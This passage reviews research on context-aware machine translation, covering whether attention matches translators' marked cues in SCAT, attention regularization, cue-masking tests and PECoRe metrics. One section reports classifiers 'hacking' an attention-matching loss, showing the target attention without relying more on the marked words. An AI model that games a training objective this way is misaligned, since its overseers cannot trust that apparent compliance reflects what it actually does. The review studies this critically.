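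CoreNLP makes mistakes, so the researchers also asked human assessors to mark the antecedent of "it" in 500 examples, or to say that there was none. The assessors linked "it" to a noun in the previous sentence in 79 percent of the examples. In those examples, the model's attention matched the assessors' choice 72 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for CoreNLP and 54 percent for always choosing the last noun. Attention's lead over the last-noun rule was 18 points, up from 6 when it was scored against CoreNLP, so the CoreNLP comparison had probably understated how well attention matched the antecedent.

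The model and CoreNLP also made different mistakes. Only the model's attention was right in 19 percent of the cases, only CoreNLP was right in 24 percent, and both were wrong in 4 percent. This makes it less likely that both were following the same shallow rule.

This is good evidence that the attention had learned something about antecedents, but the test was fairly easy. The context was a single sentence, and Voita and colleagues drew the examples from cases where CoreNLP had already found a link to a noun. The assessors marked what "it" referred to, whereas the SCAT translators marked which words would help someone choose a translation.

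The score also leaves out much of the attention. The model attended mostly to the special tokens at the beginning and end of the previous sentence, which Voita and colleagues suspect was how it avoided taking information from the context. They excluded these tokens and punctuation when looking for the highest weight. On average over the test set, only 0.376 of the attention from "it" went to context words rather than these excluded tokens, and no other word had a higher share. A model can therefore pick the right antecedent 72 percent of the time while putting only a modest share of its attention on that antecedent.

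### How the SCAT baseline scored

Yin and colleagues measured agreement with SCAT on 1,000 examples, using a model that received five previous sentences in each language and was not trained on the human marks. They calculated a score for every head in every layer and reported the best score for each kind of attention.

| Measure | Encoder self-attention | Decoder cross-attention | Decoder self-attention | Uniform attention |
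|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Probes needed (lower is better) | 8.5 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 12.6 |

They conclude that encoder self-attention agrees reasonably well with the translators and that the two kinds of decoder attention agree very poorly. The second conclusion looks solid. Decoder self-attention is the only kind that covers the earlier French, where translators put most of their marks, and even its best head needed more probes than uniform attention. Both kinds of decoder attention have the same KL divergence as uniform attention.

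The 0.61 for encoder self-attention is harder to interpret because, for a single marked token, a KL divergence of 3.2 corresponds to an attention mass of only about 0.04. The best attention mass and the best divergence may have come from different heads. Or one head may have put nearly all its attention on the mark in many examples and almost none in others, which could produce a high average divergence because a few tiny weights can greatly increase it.

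The 0.61 probably describes only the minority of examples with an English mark. Encoder self-attention covers only the English text. With five sentences of context in each language, as in these examples, translators marked an English word in at most about 15 percent of their annotations. If the average had counted all the other examples as zero, it could not have reached 0.61.

Some of those English marks may not be useful cues either. Yin and colleagues counted the marked English words in pronoun examples by part of speech, and 2,676 of the 5,733 were pronouns. The highlights in SCAT sometimes include the ambiguous pronoun itself. If the average included such examples, a head in which every token attends to itself would score very well on them without finding any supporting cue. We can't tell from the published scores how much this contributed.

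### The problem with reporting the best head

The model has 48 heads for each kind of attention, and taking the best of the 48 inflates the agreement score. If each head put all its attention on one of ten tokens at random, a particular head would have a 10 percent chance of landing on the marked token, but the chance that at least one of the 48 did would be over 99 percent.

Over hundreds of examples this sort of luck averages out, so it can't explain a score of 0.61. But heads also attend in stable patterns. One might always attend to the nearest noun, and another to the start of the previous sentence. With 48 heads, at least one is likely to match the translators' marks fairly often, whether or not the model uses that head to choose the pronoun. The comparison with uniform attention doesn't correct for this, because uniform attention gives a single score, not the best of 48. A fairer baseline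 would be the best score among 48 heads in an untrained model, or the best score after shuffling the human marks.

People usually ask whether the model as a whole attends to the cues that translators mark. The best head's score shows only that at least one head's attention resembles the marks.

Sarti and colleagues included the best attention head for each dataset in their comparison of attribution methods, as "Attention Best". They describe it as a best-case estimate that isn't viable in real use, because nobody knows beforehand which head will be best. Finding it takes human marks, and someone who already has those marks has less need of the attribution. In one worked example in their code, they use head 8 of layer 5, which they say "was found empirically to align well with human intuition". Choosing a head this way is fine for a demonstration, but it would be circular to use its agreement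 with people on the same data as evidence that the model is plausible.

A simple remedy is to choose the head on one set of examples and report its score on another. Averaging over all heads, as Voita and colleagues did, removes the need to choose one, but it can hide a single useful head among dozens that do other things. Sarti and colleagues therefore also tested the average over all heads and layers.

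### Judging attention heatmaps

Dinarelli, Niaouri and colleagues (2023) tried to make this kind of evaluation more direct by having people look at the attention. Their paper, *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Models Analysis And Evaluation Through Attention*, used an English–German corpus in which annotators had already marked coreference links. It compared a multi-encoder model, which encodes each context sentence separately and received only English context, with a concatenation model that received context in both languages. Both models received three previous sentences.

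They averaged the attention over heads. Then, in each context sentence of $N$ tokens, they removed all weights of $1/N$ or less and divided the rest by the largest weight. In the ten-token example, only the fourth and sixth tokens would remain, with weights of 1.0 and 0.83.

They then used three measures: how often the antecedent had the highest weight in its sentence, how often it had any weight left, and its average weight. The results are for the whole corpus of 2,280 sentences.

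| Measure | Multi-encoder, English context | Concatenation, English context | Concatenation, German context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight on antecedent | 45.91% | 10.45% | 13.25% |
| Any weight left on antecedent | 88.83% | 50.98% | 33.22% |
| Average weight | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Dinarelli and colleagues also inspected heatmaps by hand for 73 selected examples, looking only at the English side. They found the highest weight on the antecedent in 58.1 percent of cases for the multi-encoder model and 41.5 percent for the concatenation model. The automatic measure gave 49.31 and 9.49 percent on the same examples. They point out that the trend is the same. Both methods do rank the multi-encoder model higher, but the concatenation model's manual figure is more than four times its automatic one. One reason may be that the people inspecting the heatmaps counted about 220 mentions, including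 some that the corpus had not annotated. They may also have ignored the high weights that both models put on commas and end-of-sentence markers.

The ranking is surprising because the multi-encoder model does far better on all three attention measures but worse on ContraPro, the contrastive test of German pronouns. It chose the right translation 61.09 percent of the time, compared with 74.39 percent for the concatenation model. Dinarelli and colleagues argue that their measures test context use more directly than contrastive evaluation, in which a model only scores given sentences. This argument is not enough to justify measures that rank the model that is worse at choosing pronouns higher.

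Part of the explanation may be that they analysed only the last layer of the concatenation model's encoder and decoder, and did not analyse cross-attention, through which the model could also get information. In one passage, the model correctly translated three occurrences of "it" that referred to "homosexuality", although they found no significant attention to a correct cue in either language.

In another example, the pronoun "It" referred to a parasite, but the concatenation model gave its highest attention to "drug" and none to "parasite". In German, "Parasiten" (parasite) is masculine and "Medikament" (drug) is neuter. The model wrongly translated "It" as the neuter "Es", which matches the gender of "Medikament". All the agreement measures would count this attention as a failure, but it offers a more plausible explanation of the mistake than attention to "parasite" would have.

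## Training attention toward the marked words

A model that attends to "drug" instead of "parasite" might choose better pronouns if it learned to attend to the right noun. Yin and colleagues tested this idea with SCAT by adding a loss, called attention regularization, when training translation models. The loss grows as a model's attention departs from the translators' marks. In their published example, the regularized model chooses the correct "il" for the infirmary line and attends most to "report".

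### The added loss

The added loss is based on the KL divergence that Yin and colleagues also use as an agreement score. It again compares $\hat h$, the human marks turned into a distribution, with $a$, one head's attention weights for the ambiguous pronoun. The paper prints the added term as

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = -\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat h \,\|\, a)$$

with a weight $\lambda$ of 10. The minus sign must be a slip. Training minimizes the loss, and with this sign a larger divergence would make the loss smaller, so the model would learn to move its attention away from the marked words. The evident intention is to add the divergence to the translation loss:

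$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\, \mathrm{KL}(\hat h \,\|\, a)$$

Yin and colleagues divide the term by the input length $n$, so the penalty is milder than it sounds. For an input of 100 tokens, the weight of 10 becomes 0.1.

To see what the penalty does, note that a head first computes a raw score $s_j$ for each token and then rescales the scores into weights that sum to one. The derivative of the divergence with respect to a raw score is

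$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_j} = a_j - \hat h_j$$

and training moves the score in the opposite direction. Take the earlier ten-token example, where the only marked token has a weight of 0.30 and its closest rival has 0.25. The derivative is −0.70 for the marked token and 0.25 for the rival. Training therefore raises the score of the marked token and lowers all the others, the rival's most of all.

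When translators mark several words, the penalty pushes the head to split its attention equally among them. In the "ces vedettes, elles" example, if a head put 0.9 of its attention on "vedettes", the penalty would lower that share, even though that word alone is enough to determine the gender.

Yin and colleagues trained on 11,471 SCAT examples and 16 million subtitle pairs, and kept another 1,000 SCAT examples for testing. Each batch came from SCAT with probability 0.2, and on those batches training minimized both the translation loss and the attention penalty.

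They applied the penalty only to the first head of each layer they regularized. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) later chose heads by intervention instead. Fine-tuning those heads raised pronoun accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

### Training from scratch or after pre-training

Yin and colleagues compared two regularized models with a baseline that had no attention penalty. They trained one with the penalty from the start, beginning with random weights. They trained the other on translation first and added the penalty only in a second phase.

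The table shows their main results. COMET is a neural metric that predicts human judgments of translation quality. The pronoun F-measure measures how well the pronouns in the model's own translations match the reference. The "held-out pronouns" are 4,015 examples from Lopes and colleagues' test set that were not used for regularization.

| Measure | Baseline | Penalty from scratch | Penalty after pre-training |
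|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, reference French as context | 33.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| BLEU, model's own French as context | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| COMET, reference French as context | 41.7 | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| COMET, model's own French as context | 37.1 | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| F-measure, ambiguous pronouns | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| F-measure, other words | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Contrastive accuracy, held-out pronouns | 90.0 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
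| Contrastive accuracy, Bawden pronouns | 60.0 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| Contrastive accuracy, Bawden word choice | 55.0 | 56.0 | 52.5 |

The from-scratch model improves on nearly every measure. The pre-trained model produces the best pronouns in its own translations but loses 4.8 points of COMET and 1.2 of BLEU when the context is the reference French. Yin and colleagues say only that it "does not improve general translation scores significantly", which understates these losses.

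The gains on the Bawden pronoun set are uncertain. Of the 200 items, the from-scratch model got 18 more right than the baseline, and the pre-trained model only 5 more. Yin and colleagues tested significance by resampling the test examples from a single training run, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they retrained the models. The baseline is also weak. The ordinary 2to2 model of Lopes and colleagues scored 82.5 percent on the same set, well above the best regularized model. Part of that gap may be because the 2to2 model trained with one previous sentence, as the test provides, while Yin and colleagues' models trained with five.

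Neither regularized model improved significantly at distinguishing word senses. Yin and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the SCAT marks come from pronoun examples and mostly indicate gender, which is of little use for deciding whether a "bow" is a weapon or a ribbon.

The paper also doesn't make clear which attention the penalty applied to in the pre-trained model. For the from-scratch model, Yin and colleagues regularized self-attention in the top encoder layer, cross-attention in the top decoder layer and self-attention in the bottom decoder layer. For the pre-trained model, they report regularizing self-attention in the top decoder layer in one passage and encoder self-attention in another. The scores above match the appendix's results for decoder self-attention, but the appendix gives identical scores for regularizing all three types of attention together, so one of those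 rows may be a copying error.

### Marks or extra practice

Some of the improvement may come from the SCAT examples rather than the marks. A fifth of the batches came from only 11,471 examples, so if batches were of similar size, a model trained on each one about 350 times as often as on an ordinary subtitle pair. Every example contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the set they come from has as many feminine pronouns as masculine ones. A model could learn from these examples to stop defaulting to the masculine, even without the attention penalty. Training a model on the same batches without the penalty would separate the two explanations, but Yin and colleagues report no such model.

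Their results for regularizing one kind of attention at a time make this a serious possibility.

| Attention with the penalty | BLEU, from scratch | Pronoun F-measure, from scratch | BLEU, after pre-training | Pronoun F-measure, after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 33.8 | 0.47 | 32.3 | 0.48 |
| Decoder cross-attention | 33.8 | 0.47 | 32.3 | 0.47 |
| Decoder self-attention | 33.1 | 0.41 | 32.3 | 0.48 |

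After pre-training, the scores are nearly the same no matter where the penalty applies. This suggests that both the better pronouns and the lower BLEU come from something these models share, such as the second phase of training on SCAT.

The from-scratch results are also odd, because regularizing decoder self-attention produced the smallest gain even though most of the marks are in the French, which only decoder self-attention covers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit more from attention to the source because it has to translate, whereas the people who made the marks only had to choose between two translations. That could be true, but it doesn't explain how a penalty based on so few English marks could raise the F-measure from 0.36 to 0.47.

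### Did the models learn to agree?

Agreement with the marks rose in the decoder on the 1,000 test examples. The next table gives the attention mass on marked words, again for the best head of each kind.

| Attention | Baseline | Penalty from scratch | Penalty after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Decoder cross-attention | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Decoder self-attention | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

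In decoder self-attention, the number of tokens one has to check to find a marked word fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in the model trained from scratch and to 10.0 in the pre-trained model. Attention mass increased most in the pre-trained model's cross-attention, although Yin and colleagues do not report applying the penalty there in either of the paper's two accounts. They take such changes as a sign that regularizing one part of a model can guide other parts.

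The KL divergence, which the penalty was meant to reduce, changed less. It fell from 3.6 to 3.5 for decoder self-attention and from 3.6 to 3.2 for cross-attention, and stayed at 3.2 for encoder self-attention. Both regularized models have these same figures, even though their attention mass differs a lot. The models therefore learned to agree with the marks only partly, and how much depends on the measure.

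### Masking the cues

A model's attention could agree more with the marked words without the model relying on them, so Yin and colleagues masked parts of the context and repeated the contrastive evaluation on SCAT. If a model relies on the marked words, masking them should lower its accuracy more than masking other words. For comparison, they also masked random context words, each with a probability of 0.1. The table shows accuracy in percent.

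| What was masked | Baseline | Penalty from scratch | Penalty after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Marked cues | 75.1 | 69.4 | 55.0 |
| Random words | 76.0 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| English context | 65.5 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| French context | 70.6 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| All context | 65.3 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

Masking the marked cues lowers the baseline's score by 7.4 points, the from-scratch model's by 15.0 and the pre-trained model's by 31.7. Masking random words lowers each score by 6 to 8 points, so the regularized models depend on the particular words that translators marked and aren't simply more sensitive to missing words. Without the marked words, the pre-trained model is barely better than guessing between the two translations.

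This evidence is much better than an agreement score, because the experiment changed the input and measured the effect on the model's decision. The baseline and the from-scratch model lose more when the English context is missing, while the pre-trained model loses more when the French context is missing. Translators also found most of their cues in the French context.

Yin and colleagues conclude from the baseline's small drop that ordinary context-aware models do not use the relevant context, but the results don't quite support this. The random condition masks a tenth of the words in ten sentences, which is probably several words per example, while the paper's part-of-speech counts imply only about one marked word per annotation. If the baseline loses 7.4 points from one masked cue and 6.5 from several random words, a cue affects its score more than an ordinary word does. Masking the whole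 context lowers the baseline's score by 17.2 points, so masking the cues alone removes over two fifths of what it gains from context.

The same imbalance strengthens the result for the regularized models, which lose far more when the smaller number of words is masked. But many of the random words are punctuation or words like "of", whereas most cues are nouns and pronouns. A fairer test would mask as many unmarked nouns and pronouns as cues, and repeat this over several training runs, since each column of the table comes from a single run.

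Surprisingly, the pre-trained model does worse without the marked cues (55.0) than without any context at all (68.7). Yin and colleagues suggest that the remaining irrelevant context may mislead it. In the infirmary example, without "rapport", the model might rely on the feminine "la". Another, simpler explanation may be that the masking also removed marked words in the current French sentence, which the model still had when only the previous sentences were missing. About half of the full-context annotations include such a mark, for example on an adjective that agrees with the pronoun.

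### When the agreement score is also the training target

Agreement with human marks is informative about an ordinary model partly because its training did not reward agreement. Regularization does reward it, so a regularized model's attention head may attend to "rapport" either because the model uses the word to choose "il" or only because attending to it reduces the penalty.

The penalty covers one of the eight heads in a layer, so the other seven can carry different information to the pronoun. By the top layer, the vector at the position of "report" may also contain information from "her" and other nearby words, so we can't tell from a high weight on that position which word's information the model took.

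Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed that this can happen in practice. They trained sentiment classifiers to match human rationales, then measured plausibility both with the attribution method used in training and with others that were not. Their score is an area under a curve, where 50 means that marked words rank no higher than unmarked ones on average.

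When Ferreira and colleagues trained attention in the top layer, its score rose from 35.6 to 78.6. ALTI, a method that follows contributions through all the layers, rose only from 59.0 to 64.5, and DecompX, another such method, went from 58.5 to 58.4. The improvement in attention was limited to the top layer. They call this "hacking" the loss, because the classifier satisfied it without relying much more on the marked words. The scores are averages over 15 training runs, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

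They could make the classifier rely more on the marked words, but its classification got worse. This required an attribution method that covers the whole model and a strict limit on how far its scores could differ from the human rationales. With attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, the DecompX score without the final classification layer rose from 57.5 to 81.3, while classification F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1. The milder training on top-layer attention had slightly improved classification of reviews from other sources (from 91.0 to 93.1 on one film dataset) without making the classifier rely more on the marked words. Better performance after training on rationales is therefore not evidence that the rationales changed what the model relies on.

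SCAT's penalty resembles the version that the classifiers could get around, because it applies to attention in individual layers. The higher agreement and better pronouns that Yin and colleagues report would not, on their own, rule out that their model got around the penalty too. The masking results are some evidence against this, because a model that had only learned to display the right attention would not lose 31.7 points when the marked words are masked.

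The reply is partial because masking tests dependence on the cues directly and doesn't show that the agreement score is a valid measure of it. The baseline depends on the cues least, the from-scratch model more, and the pre-trained model most. Attention mass in the decoder increases in the same order, but in the encoder it is highest for the baseline. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) also found that a head's average attention to a cue need not relate to performance. Masking doesn't show that the penalty created the dependence either, since thousands of extra examples with ambiguous pronouns could also teach a model to look for antecedents.

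### Later results from text classification

Recent studies of training toward human rationales mostly concern text classification, and they confirm that such training can greatly increase agreement with them. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) concludes that supervision can make attention somewhat more plausible without reducing accuracy.

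The gain in agreement can be much larger than any gain in faithfulness. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a single head of a BERT classifier toward the words that annotators had marked as hateful or offensive, also with a weight of 10. On one plausibility score, where an explanation is a match if it overlaps the human one by more than half, their model scored 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention.

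Eilertsen and colleagues also removed the highlighted words and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell, a score called comprehensiveness. It was 0.417 after training and 0.447 for ordinary BERT, so training did not make the highlighted words matter more to the decision. When they kept only the highlighted words, the trained model did better than ordinary BERT, becoming slightly more confident instead of less. They describe their explanations as more faithful, but only the second measure supports that.

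Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, repeated this training with different versions of the human marks, including a control that replaced them with randomly sampled tokens. On the English data, the random version scored 0.557 on the overlap measure, slightly above the 0.539 for marks chosen by majority vote. It did worse on a measure of how well the attention ranked the marked words (0.681 against 0.753). On the Portuguese data, where annotators agreed more, random marks scored 0.373 on overlap and majority marks scored 0.716. Each result comes from one random seed, but the English one shows why a control is needed before attributing a high score to human marks. Yin and colleagues did not train a model on shuffled or random marks.

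Whether rationales improve the classifier itself seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) applied an attention loss to the last attention layer of four models, on 14 versions of classification tasks from six datasets, with three training runs each. Unlike in the SCAT study, the comparison model learned from the same examples without the attention loss. Average performance improved in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Most of BERT's improvements were consistent across runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were.

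Their clearest success was in recognizing arguments on topics absent from training, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14 percent, compared with 1 percent on familiar topics. This fits the hope that marks keep a model from relying on accidental features of its training data, but the other three models did not improve consistently on unfamiliar topics.

Kamp and colleagues also tried to predict when training on rationales would help. They measured sufficiency, the change in a model's confidence in the right answer when only the rationale remains, and expected rationales that suffice for a decision to help most in training. They found no reliable relation between sufficiency and the benefit of training. A rationale can contain everything needed for the answer and still teach the model little, perhaps because the model already used those words.

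In their hate-speech experiments, training on every word that any annotator had marked mostly worked better than training only on words that all of them had marked. SCAT's sparse marks are closer to the second, narrower set. Collecting several translators' marks for each example might therefore produce better training data as well as a fairer test.

Yin and colleagues proposed recording translators' eye movements. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kozlova and colleagues used eye-tracking data to guide models in working out what pronouns refer to. This mostly brought no improvement over ordinary training.

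## Finding which translated words depended on the context

The comparisons with SCAT all begin with an ambiguous pronoun that someone picked in advance. They don't test the rest of the translation, although the context may have changed other words too.

Sarti and colleagues illustrate the limits of this procedure with the English sentence "A report about the Impressionists has/have won the writing competition." A language model receives the words up to "Impressionists", and an attribution method scores each word for its contribution to the prediction of "has". Because "has" must agree with "report", the model's rationale counts as plausible if "report" gets the highest score.

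This test covers a single link, which the tester knew about from grammar. It can't show whether "report" also helped the model predict "writing" later in the sentence. A model that behaves sensibly can also fail the test. The article "A" introduces a singular noun, so it is good evidence for "has", and the training data may have contained "A" and "has" together more often than "report" and "has". But if "A" gets the highest score, the rationale still counts as implausible.

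*When Does Translation Require Context?* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) similarly criticizes contrastive test sets for measuring the use of context only on the phenomena their creators had in mind.

Sarti and colleagues presented PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance) in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It first searches the whole translation, rather than starting from a chosen word, to find context-sensitive tokens, whose prediction changes appreciably when the model doesn't have the context. It then attributes each of those tokens to cues.

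### One translation, scored twice

The model translates a sentence with its context, then scores the same translation without the context. PECoRe compares the two predictions at every token.

In one example, the model with context writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine "they"). Without context, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", with a masculine pronoun and a different word order. Comparing these sentences position by position would pair "Sont" with "Ils", which is useless. PECoRe therefore uses forced decoding. It feeds the translation made with context to the model one token at a time, without the context, and records what the model predicts next. After "Sont-", the model predicts "elles" with the context and "ils" without it.

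Let $\hat y$ be the translation produced with context, $x$ the current source sentence, and $C$ the source and target context. The two probabilities for token $i$ are

$$P_{\text{ctx}}(\hat y_i) = P(\hat y_i \mid x, \hat y_{<i}, C) \qquad P_{\text{no-ctx}}(\hat y_i) = P(\hat y_i \mid x, \hat y_{<i})$$

The two inputs differ only in the context $C$, so any difference between the outputs must come from $C$, provided the same model produces both. Two separately trained models could disagree because of their training.

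Forced decoding also hides some effects of the context. In a passage about trade, the context led a model to translate "goods" as the masculine "biens" instead of the feminine "marchandises", which also changed "taxed" from "taxées" to "taxés". PECoRe flagged "biens" but not "taxés" because, according to Sarti and colleagues, "taxés" doesn't depend directly on the context. Forced decoding had already given the model without context the word "biens", so that model would have favored a masculine form too. This helps to locate the word where the context made the difference, but the number of flagged tokens understates how much of the translation changed.

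### Measuring the change

PECoRe needs a metric that turns the two predictions into one score per token. The simplest is the probability difference:

$$P_{\text{diff}} = P_{\text{ctx}}(\hat y_i) - P_{\text{no-ctx}}(\hat y_i)$$

Let $p$ be the token's probability with context and $q$ its probability without it. The likelihood ratio (LR) divides $p$ by the sum of both:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{p}{p + q}$$

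A value of 0.5 means that the context made no difference to the token. Pointwise contextual cross-mutual information (P-CXMI) is the logarithm of one probability divided by the other:

$$\text{P-CXMI} = \log \frac{p}{q}$$

These three metrics consider only the token that the model wrote. KL divergence, which also served as an agreement score for SCAT, here compares the predictions for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

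$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} P_{\text{ctx}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

Suppose the model has three options for a pronoun. With the context, it gives "elle" a probability of 0.70, "il" 0.20 and some other word 0.10. Without the context, "elle" gets 0.20, "il" 0.70 and the other word still 0.10. The model writes "elle", so the probability difference is 0.50, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, and P-CXMI is ln 3.5, or about 1.25 nats. The KL divergence is

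$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.20} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.70} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.63 \text{ nats}$$

All four metrics agree that the context mattered here. The next table adds two invented cases in which they disagree.

| Prediction with context | Prediction without context | Word written | Difference | LR | P-CXMI | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elle 0.70, il 0.20, other 0.10 | elle 0.20, il 0.70, other 0.10 | elle | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
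| il 0.60, elle 0.35, other 0.05 | il 0.90, elle 0.05, other 0.05 | il | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.44 |
| elle 0.50, il 0.45, other 0.05 | elle 0.50, il 0.05, other 0.45 | elle | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

In the middle row, the context makes "il" less likely, but the model still writes it. In the last row, the context changes only the probabilities of the alternatives. KL divergence is well above zero in both rows, while the other metrics are low. KL divergence is therefore more sensitive to the presence of context, but it doesn't show whether the context favoured the word the model wrote.

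A demonstration that Sarti and colleagues published with their code has this ambiguity. The text describes a stolen cow, "a beautiful animal", and ends by saying that nobody could foresee "it" would disappear. The model translates "it" as "il" with or without the context, but the KL divergence at "il" is 0.412, well above the sentence's threshold of 0.14. The French word for "cow" is feminine and the word for "animal" is masculine, so the context could have made "il" either more or less likely.

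### The sign of P-CXMI

The formula for P-CXMI that Sarti and colleagues print has an extra minus sign in front of the logarithm. They credit the metric to *When Does Translation Require Context?*, which defines it as

$$-\log \frac{q}{p}$$

This equals the earlier version without the minus sign, and it is positive when the context makes a word more likely. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) had introduced CXMI, an average of the same quantity over a whole corpus, and Mohammed and Niculae also interpret positive CXMI values this way.

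With the printed sign, "elle" in the first row of the table would score −1.25, and a selector that picks high scores would not select it. The error is probably only in the formula, since P-CXMI did well in the paper's experiments. The code in Inseq, the interpretability library that now includes PECoRe, also has a minus sign. It divides the probability under an "original" input by the probability under a "contrastive" one, so the sign is right only if the original input is the one without context.

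The likelihood ratio and P-CXMI contain the same information. If $r$ is a token's probability with context divided by its probability without context, the likelihood ratio is $r/(1+r)$ and P-CXMI is $\log r$. Both rise with $r$, so they rank the tokens of a sentence identically. They can still select different tokens when a selector applies a threshold, because P-CXMI has no upper limit and one extreme token can raise its threshold a lot.

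### Relative context saliency

The last metric uses gradients. It measures how sensitive the probability difference is to each input token. Relative context saliency is the context's share of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_{c \in C} \lVert \nabla_c P_{\text{diff}} \rVert}{\sum_{t \in X} \lVert \nabla_t P_{\text{diff}} \rVert}$$

Here $X$ contains all the input tokens: the context, the current source sentence and the translation so far. The double bars stand for the length of the gradient vector. If the lengths add up to 3 for the context tokens and 9 for all the others, the score is 0.25.

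This score measures what share of the model's sensitivity involves the context. Unlike the other metrics, it doesn't measure whether the model would have predicted something else without the context.

### How often the models needed the context

Sarti and colleagues tested a small and a large version of OpusMT, which translates from English to French, and mBART-50, a larger model with 50 target languages. They first fine-tuned each model on 242,000 English–French examples from the IWSLT 2017 evaluation campaign. Their training script randomly sets how many previous sentences each example includes as context, so about a fifth of the examples had none. They then fine-tuned the models further on the pronoun examples in SCAT's training set.

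Accuracy was the share of examples in which the annotated word appeared in the output when a model translated freely. This test is harder than contrastive evaluation, since a model can fail by writing a synonym or rephrasing the sentence. Before fine-tuning, the large OpusMT model produced the expected pronoun in 16 percent of SCAT+ examples, below the 50 percent that guessing between "il" and "elle" would give. One likely reason is that the model often translated "it" as "ce" or "ça".

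They then translated the same examples without context to see which correct word choices had depended on it. The table gives percentages for the large OpusMT model after fine-tuning with source and target context. The last column is the first column minus the second.

| Test set | Correct | Correct only with context | Correct without context too |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 83 | 58 | 25 |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 68 | 31 | 37 |
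| DiscEval-MT, word choice | 38 | 10 | 28 |

On SCAT+, about 70 percent of the correct choices needed the context. The share was less than half for the DiscEval-MT pronouns and about a quarter for word choice. The other two models show the same pattern, with 59 and 55 percent of SCAT+ examples correct only with context, compared with 7 percent of word-choice examples for each model. The fine-tuning probably raised the SCAT+ figures, because it used examples from the same collection of subtitles.

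Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in how often they need the context, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well a model uses it. Two versions of the large OpusMT model both got 83 percent right on SCAT+. The version with only source context got 41 percent right solely because of the context, compared with 58 percent for the version with both source and target context.

Sarti and colleagues find that the choices a model gets right without context match its defaults, such as the masculine pronoun or the most common sense of a word. In the infirmary example, "il" agrees with "rapport", but a model that always used the masculine would also write "il", so the correct pronoun is not evidence that the model used the noun.

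The model may still have used the context, which could have raised the probability of "il" from 0.55 to 0.95 without changing the output. Such an effect can occur, as in the stolen-cow example, where "il" was the same in both translations but had a high KL divergence. Sarti and colleagues consider context unlikely to be involved when the word stays the same, and they mostly set these cases aside. It would be safer to say that one needs to compare the probabilities as well as the outputs to tell whether the context had an effect.

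### Which metrics found the annotated words

Sarti and colleagues next tested whether relative context saliency, the likelihood ratio, P-CXMI and KL divergence flagged the ambiguous words that the datasets identify as depending on context. Each metric flagged tokens that scored more than one standard deviation above the mean. They scored the metrics with macro F1, which gives almost 0.5 to a method that flags nothing, and included a baseline that flagged tokens at random about as often as annotated words occur.

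The annotated words are in the reference translations, while the metrics scored the models' own translations. Scoring the references would have avoided this mismatch, but a model may behave unusually when it has to predict text that it wouldn't have written. Sarti and colleagues therefore used an automatic word aligner to transfer the labels to the models' translations. They regard the result as a good approximation, though some labels will be on the wrong word.

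For all three models, the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI identified the annotated words well in the examples that were correct only with context. They did worse on the full test sets, particularly for word choice. KL divergence did as well or better, and it is now the Inseq default for this step. Relative context saliency did poorly.

The good results on the context-dependent examples are less impressive than they seem, because an example belongs to this group only if the model writes the right word with context and fails to write it without. The probability of that word will usually fall when the context is missing, and the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI measure this drop. High scores on this group mostly show that the annotated word stood out from the other words in the sentence. For word choice, the group is also tiny, with about 20 examples (10 percent of 200).

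The lower scores on the full test sets are ambiguous for a different reason. These sets include many sentences where the model may have chosen the annotated word without using the context. A metric that correctly leaves such a word unflagged loses points, because the label marks a word that *should* depend on context. The score therefore reflects both how well the metric detects context use and how often the model uses context. For word choice, so few correct answers needed the context that the model may be responsible for much of the low score.

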